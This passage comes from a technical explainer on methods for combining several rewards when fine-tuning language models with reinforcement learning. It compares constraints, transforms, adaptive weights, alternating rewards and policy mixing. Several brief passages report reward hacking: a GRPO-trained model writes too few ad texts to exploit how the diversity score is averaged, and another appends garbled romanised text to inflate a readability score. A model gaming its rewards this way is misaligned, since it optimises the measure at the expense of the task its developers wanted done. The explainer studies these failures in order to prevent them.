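The weight is highest just before the reward crosses its threshold, so the reward overshoots before the weight has time to fall. Once the weight is negative, training pushes the reward back down. If the constraint set only a minimum, the weight would stop at zero, and the reward could keep rising if training on another reward also raised it.

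Some of their versions also change the main objective. They minimise KL divergence from the reference policy while requiring each reward to reach its threshold, rather than maximising the rewards with a KL penalty. The policy then moves only as far from the reference policy as it must to reach the thresholds.

Correlated components complicate the choice of thresholds. Suppose two rewards, x and y, both favour copying phrases from the prompt, and true quality is

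x + y − (x + y)²/2

Quality peaks at x = 1 when y is zero, and at y = 1 when x is zero. A developer who measured each reward separately would therefore set both thresholds at 1, where quality is 0. Quality is highest when x + y = 1, for example at 0.5 each. If the rewards had separate faults, so that quality was x − x²/2 + y − y²/2, thresholds of 1 would be right.

Moskovitz and colleagues looked for this effect by fitting a surface to the held-out scores as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the proxy points found for each reward separately. This supports finding the thresholds jointly. However, they did not vary the correlation between the rewards, and the peak was a prediction from the fitted surface that no run had reached.

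The main drawback is the work of finding the thresholds, which takes several training runs with regular held-out measurements, or a search that keeps trying new thresholds during one run. Liang and colleagues add that constrained training is often unstable. If no policy can meet a threshold, its weight keeps growing and eventually overwhelms the other rewards. The constraints also apply to averages, so they can't guarantee that every ad is accurate enough.

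### Flattening high scores

A developer can instead make each reward worth less as it rises. Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed this in 2024, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, using the log-sigmoid transform:

u = −log(1 + e^(−(r − r₀)))

Here r is the reward model's score and r₀ is a reference score that counts as good enough. Raising r from r₀ − 2 to r₀ adds 1.43 to u, while raising it from r₀ + 2 to r₀ + 4 adds only 0.11.

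Adding transformed rewards favours responses that do reasonably well on everything. Suppose one ad scores 3 above the reference on appeal and 3 below it on accuracy, while another matches the reference on both. Their raw sums are equal, but their transformed sums are −3.10 for the uneven ad and −1.39 for the even one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if u is the transformed reward, e^u is the probability that people would prefer the response to one with the reference score. The sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the response is preferred on every component, if the results are independent.

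The transform does not enforce a minimum score on each component, since a large enough gain on a component below its reference can still outweigh a loss on another. It also depends on a well-chosen r₀. GRPO can undo much of the flattening because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. If only one component varies in the group and every response is far above r₀, the transformed scores are almost equal, but the division scales their small differences back up to the usual size.

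### Weights that change during training

Adaptive methods keep the weighted sum and adjust its weights according to how training is going. AW-GRPO, which Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, developed at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, lowers the weight of any reward that is rising quickly. It fits a straight line to each reward's recent values and uses the slope s:

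new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−ηs)

The method keeps each weight within fixed limits and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two rewards start with weights of 0.5, the first reward rises by 0.02 per step, the second falls by 0.01, and η is 10. The first reward's new weight is 0.43 and the second's is 0.57.

Ichihara and Jinnai tested it on English-to-Japanese translation with Sarashina, using BLEURT for accuracy and jReadability for ease of reading.

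| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judge's preference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| GRPO | 0.63 | 0.86 | 25.5% |
| AW-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.80 | 74.5% |

In one example, the two trained models wrote the same Japanese sentence, but the GRPO model added a garbled version in Latin letters. This raised the readability score from 0.74 to 1.0 and lowered BLEURT from 0.83 to 0.72.

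AW-GRPO gave BLEURT an average weight of 0.69. The researchers did not train with fixed weights of 0.69 and 0.31, so the benefit may have come from giving BLEURT more weight rather than from changing the weights during training.

Ichihara and Jinnai also trained Qwen3-4B to write five advertising texts for each prompt. The rewards were BLEU (word overlap with a copywriter's text), BLEURT, and diversity, measured as the average difference in meaning between the texts. With plain GRPO, the model did not write all five texts for any of the 500 test prompts. The diversity score was averaged over however many texts the model wrote, and they think the model exploited this at the expense of the other two rewards. With AW-GRPO, it failed to write all five texts for only about 4 of the 500 prompts.

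Simple rules fixed the problem without adaptive weights. When the researchers added penalties for texts of the wrong length, mismatched brackets and similar faults, plain GRPO wrote five texts every time. With these rules, AW-GRPO had 34 length violations in 2,500 texts and GRPO had 50. AW-GRPO's texts were also more varied, with 74 per cent of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 69 per cent for GRPO.

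It is unclear whether the GRPO or AW-GRPO ads would attract more clicks. CyberAgent's click simulator ranked the GRPO ads higher in 74.8 per cent of comparisons when the ads did not have to contain certain keywords. When keywords were required, it ranked the AW-GRPO ads higher in 72.2 per cent, even though the two methods then scored almost the same on the other measures.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, propose two rules. They first put the rewards on a common scale. The "inverse" rule then gives more weight to low scores:

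weight ∝ target weight / (average scaled reward + 1)

Scaled averages of −0.5 and 0.5 would give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, ignoring a bonus for metrics that the algorithm has sampled less often. The "delta" rule gives more weight to rewards that have recently risen faster, on the theory that they have more room to improve. AW-GRPO would lower the weights of those rewards.

The results were mixed. On a set of online-shopping tasks, Llama-3-8B scored 48.3 before training, 45.9 after training with equal fixed weights, 51.6 with the inverse rule and 48.3 with the delta rule. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model got worse with all three methods, falling from 36.9 to 34.7 with fixed weights, 36.3 with the inverse rule and 34.0 with the delta rule. On questions that required cited answers, the two rules scored from 1.0 point below fixed weights to 1.5 points above.

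Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), from Yuan and colleagues, multiplies three signals:

weight ∝ shortfall × volatility × lack of progress

shortfall = softplus(5 × (mean of all rewards − this reward's mean))

volatility = 1 + standard deviation / mean

lack of progress = softplus(−5 × latest change in this reward's mean)

where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that stays positive. The method smooths each mean over recent steps.

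In an example with three pass-or-fail rewards that are not changing, accuracy is at 0.2 and format and length are each at 0.9. Accuracy has a shortfall signal of 2.43 and a volatility signal of 3, while format and length each have a shortfall signal of 0.27 and a volatility signal of 1.33. Accuracy therefore gets 91 per cent of the total weight, so every correct answer outranks any wrong one, even one that passes on both format and length.

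This is how the adaptive methods did on the mathematics task where equal fixed weights had damaged accuracy.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

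AMRP was the only method that left the model more accurate than before training. It scored about 25 points lower than fixed weights on both format and length, and had the lowest mean of the trained models. DRBO's delta rule would have been the right choice for a designer who valued the three criteria equally.

In the example above, AMRP would give accuracy about twenty times the weight of each of the other rewards, far more than the two-to-one fixed weighting. A heavier fixed weight on accuracy might therefore have worked as well.

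How much each signal contributes is also uncertain. Removing the progress signal reduced AIME accuracy from 32.0 to 22.8, yet this signal should seldom change the weights much, because a rise of 0.01 in a reward's smoothed mean lowers the signal by less than 4 per cent. The size of the drop therefore suggests that chance differences between runs played a part.

### Whether adaptive weights express a preference

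With fixed weights, the designer chooses how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, and that trade-off stays the same throughout training. If the weights change during training, the more accurate of two ads may score higher at step 100 and the more persuasive one at step 200, even though neither the ads nor the designer's wishes have changed.

Some adaptive rules still amount to a definite preference, though not one the designer chose. In AW-GRPO, the slopes add up over training to roughly the total gain in each reward. If the weights start equal and stay within their limits, each one is therefore approximately proportional to

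e^(−η × total gain so far)

This favours whichever reward has gained least since the start, in the units of the scores. In DRBO's inverse rule, the weight on a reward x is proportional to 1/x (where x includes the added 1). This is the slope of log x, so equal percentage gains in x count equally. Both rules favour balance, which may be sensible when every component matters, but neither determines how much accuracy an extra sale is worth.

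DRBO and AMRP let the designer add target weights, but the effects can be hard to predict. Chen and colleagues changed the targets for fluency, correctness and citations from 1:1:1 to 1:2:3. With the delta rule, fluency had the lowest target but improved most, from 24.1 to 33.1, while correctness rose by 0.4 points and citations by 1.2. Yuan and colleagues gave AMRP a lasting two-to-one preference for accuracy, and average accuracy was 60.2, compared with 60.7 under equal preferences.

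A reward may also lag for reasons that don't justify giving it more weight. If a product has only three real selling points, a diversity score can stop rising because there are no more to add. A rule that favours low or stalled rewards will still increase the score's weight, which encourages the model to invent a fourth selling point. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP corrects imbalance between rewards but does not check whether the rewards are valid.

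### One reward at a time

Training can also alternate between rewards, using only one in each update so that they can't trade off against each other within it. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical prompts with grading criteria from experts. Their method, ARL-RR, sorts the criteria into five classes, such as accuracy, completeness and communication quality, and trains on one class per pass through the data. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.716, compared with 0.690 for the same number of updates on a weighted average of all the criteria. Gains across four model sizes ranged from 0.011 to 0.026.

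Lan and colleagues argue that averaging weakens the training signal by reducing its variance. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a narrower spread does not by itself make the advantages smaller. Another possible explanation is that each class is normalised separately, so a class with few criteria has full influence during its turn.

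The order of the classes affected the score, which averaged 0.712 over five random orders. To find a better order, the researchers trained a copy of the model on each class before every stage, using part of the data, and continued with the class whose copy scored best. When each trial used 20 per cent of the data, the final score was 0.738, but running five trials before every stage doubled the total GPU time. The search chose each class exactly three times over 15 stages, so it changed only the order.

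When rewards are trained in separate stages, communication quality can fall during the accuracy stage because that stage doesn't reward it, and the class of rewards trained last has an advantage. Very short stages would reduce both problems, but their small updates would together have nearly the same effect as training on all the separately normalised rewards at once.

A developer can also assign each prompt a single reward, as Meta did in its experiment with Love reactions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this at Alibaba with a speech-generation model in *FlowTTS-GRPO*. For each prompt, they picked one of three rewards at random (similarity to the speaker's voice, correct words or sound quality) and used it to score the whole group of recordings. They could give a reward more weight by picking it more often.

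Drawing one reward at random for each group removes differences of scale, because the scores within a group all come from the same reward. However, a weighted sum, with each reward divided by its standard deviation, converged faster, probably because each random draw uses only one of the three scores and is therefore noisier. If the developer draws reward k with probability pₖ and it gives a recording the advantage Aₖ, the average advantage over many draws is Σ pₖAₖ, which is also a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards.

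### Separate policies

If a developer trains a policy for each reward, the trade-off can wait until after training. In rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, all the policies start from the same model, and the developer then averages their parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

Changing the λ values gives a new model without more reinforcement learning. But the average of two good networks may not be good, so the method depends on the policies staying similar enough to combine.

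PRISM, from Liang and colleagues, combines the policies' predictions instead. At each token, it adds their logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities:

combined logit = Σ αₖ × logit of policy k − γ × logit of the negative policy

The negative policy learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward, and subtracting its logits makes such responses less likely. The mixture only approximates the weighted geometric mean of single-reward policies that is best under a KL penalty, because that formula applies to whole responses and PRISM rescales the probabilities at every token.

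On the two sets of science questions, where answers were scored on format and correctness, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an overall score of 62.7 with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO. Most of the difference came from format. On GPQA, for example, 81.3 per cent of answers were correctly formatted with PRISM and 26.3 per cent with GDPO, while accuracy was 33.0 per cent with PRISM and 28.4 per cent with GDPO. For Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM beat the best alternative by only 0.6 points.

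The paper reports an 8.0-point lead for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this appears to include an arithmetic error. PRISM's three GPQA scores (87.95, 29.24 and 25.67) average 47.6, while the paper gives 58.45. With the corrected average, the lead is 2.6 points.

In a tool-calling test, PRISM scored 36.2 per cent for correctness and GDPO scored 36.4, but PRISM followed the format slightly more often. Changing the mixture after training had a small effect in the intended direction. On one part of the test, correctness was 31.5 per cent when the correctness policy had more than half the weight, compared with 31.1 in the main results.

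PRISM saves memory by using one network for all its policies, each with its own learned prefix. Training each policy updates the shared network, so training for different rewards can still conflict. Generating text also takes more computation, since three rewards require four sets of predictions for every token.

### Matching the method to the failure

| Method | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
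|---|---|---|
| Gate | The model earns easy rewards without doing the main task | Groups in which every response fails |
| Lagrange multipliers | A component falls too low, or rises past its useful range | Finding the thresholds; individual responses that miss them |
| Log-sigmoid transform | A very high score makes up for a poor one | Choosing the reference score |
| Adaptive weights | One component stalls while others improve | Whether the stalled component deserves more weight |
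| One reward at a time | Rewards with large scores or spreads drown out others | Losses on the rewards not in use |
| Separate policies | The developer wants a different trade-off after training | Extra computation, and mixtures that may work poorly |

A developer can combine these methods with one another, and with separate normalisation, word-level penalties or a diversity reward such as Darling's. Liu and colleagues got their best AIME result by combining a gate with separate normalisation.

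These methods all start from the same component scores, so none of them restores a quality that no component measures. If two ads have identical scores but only one states the delivery terms, any gate, threshold or weight gives both ads the same reward, and training does not favour the one with the terms.
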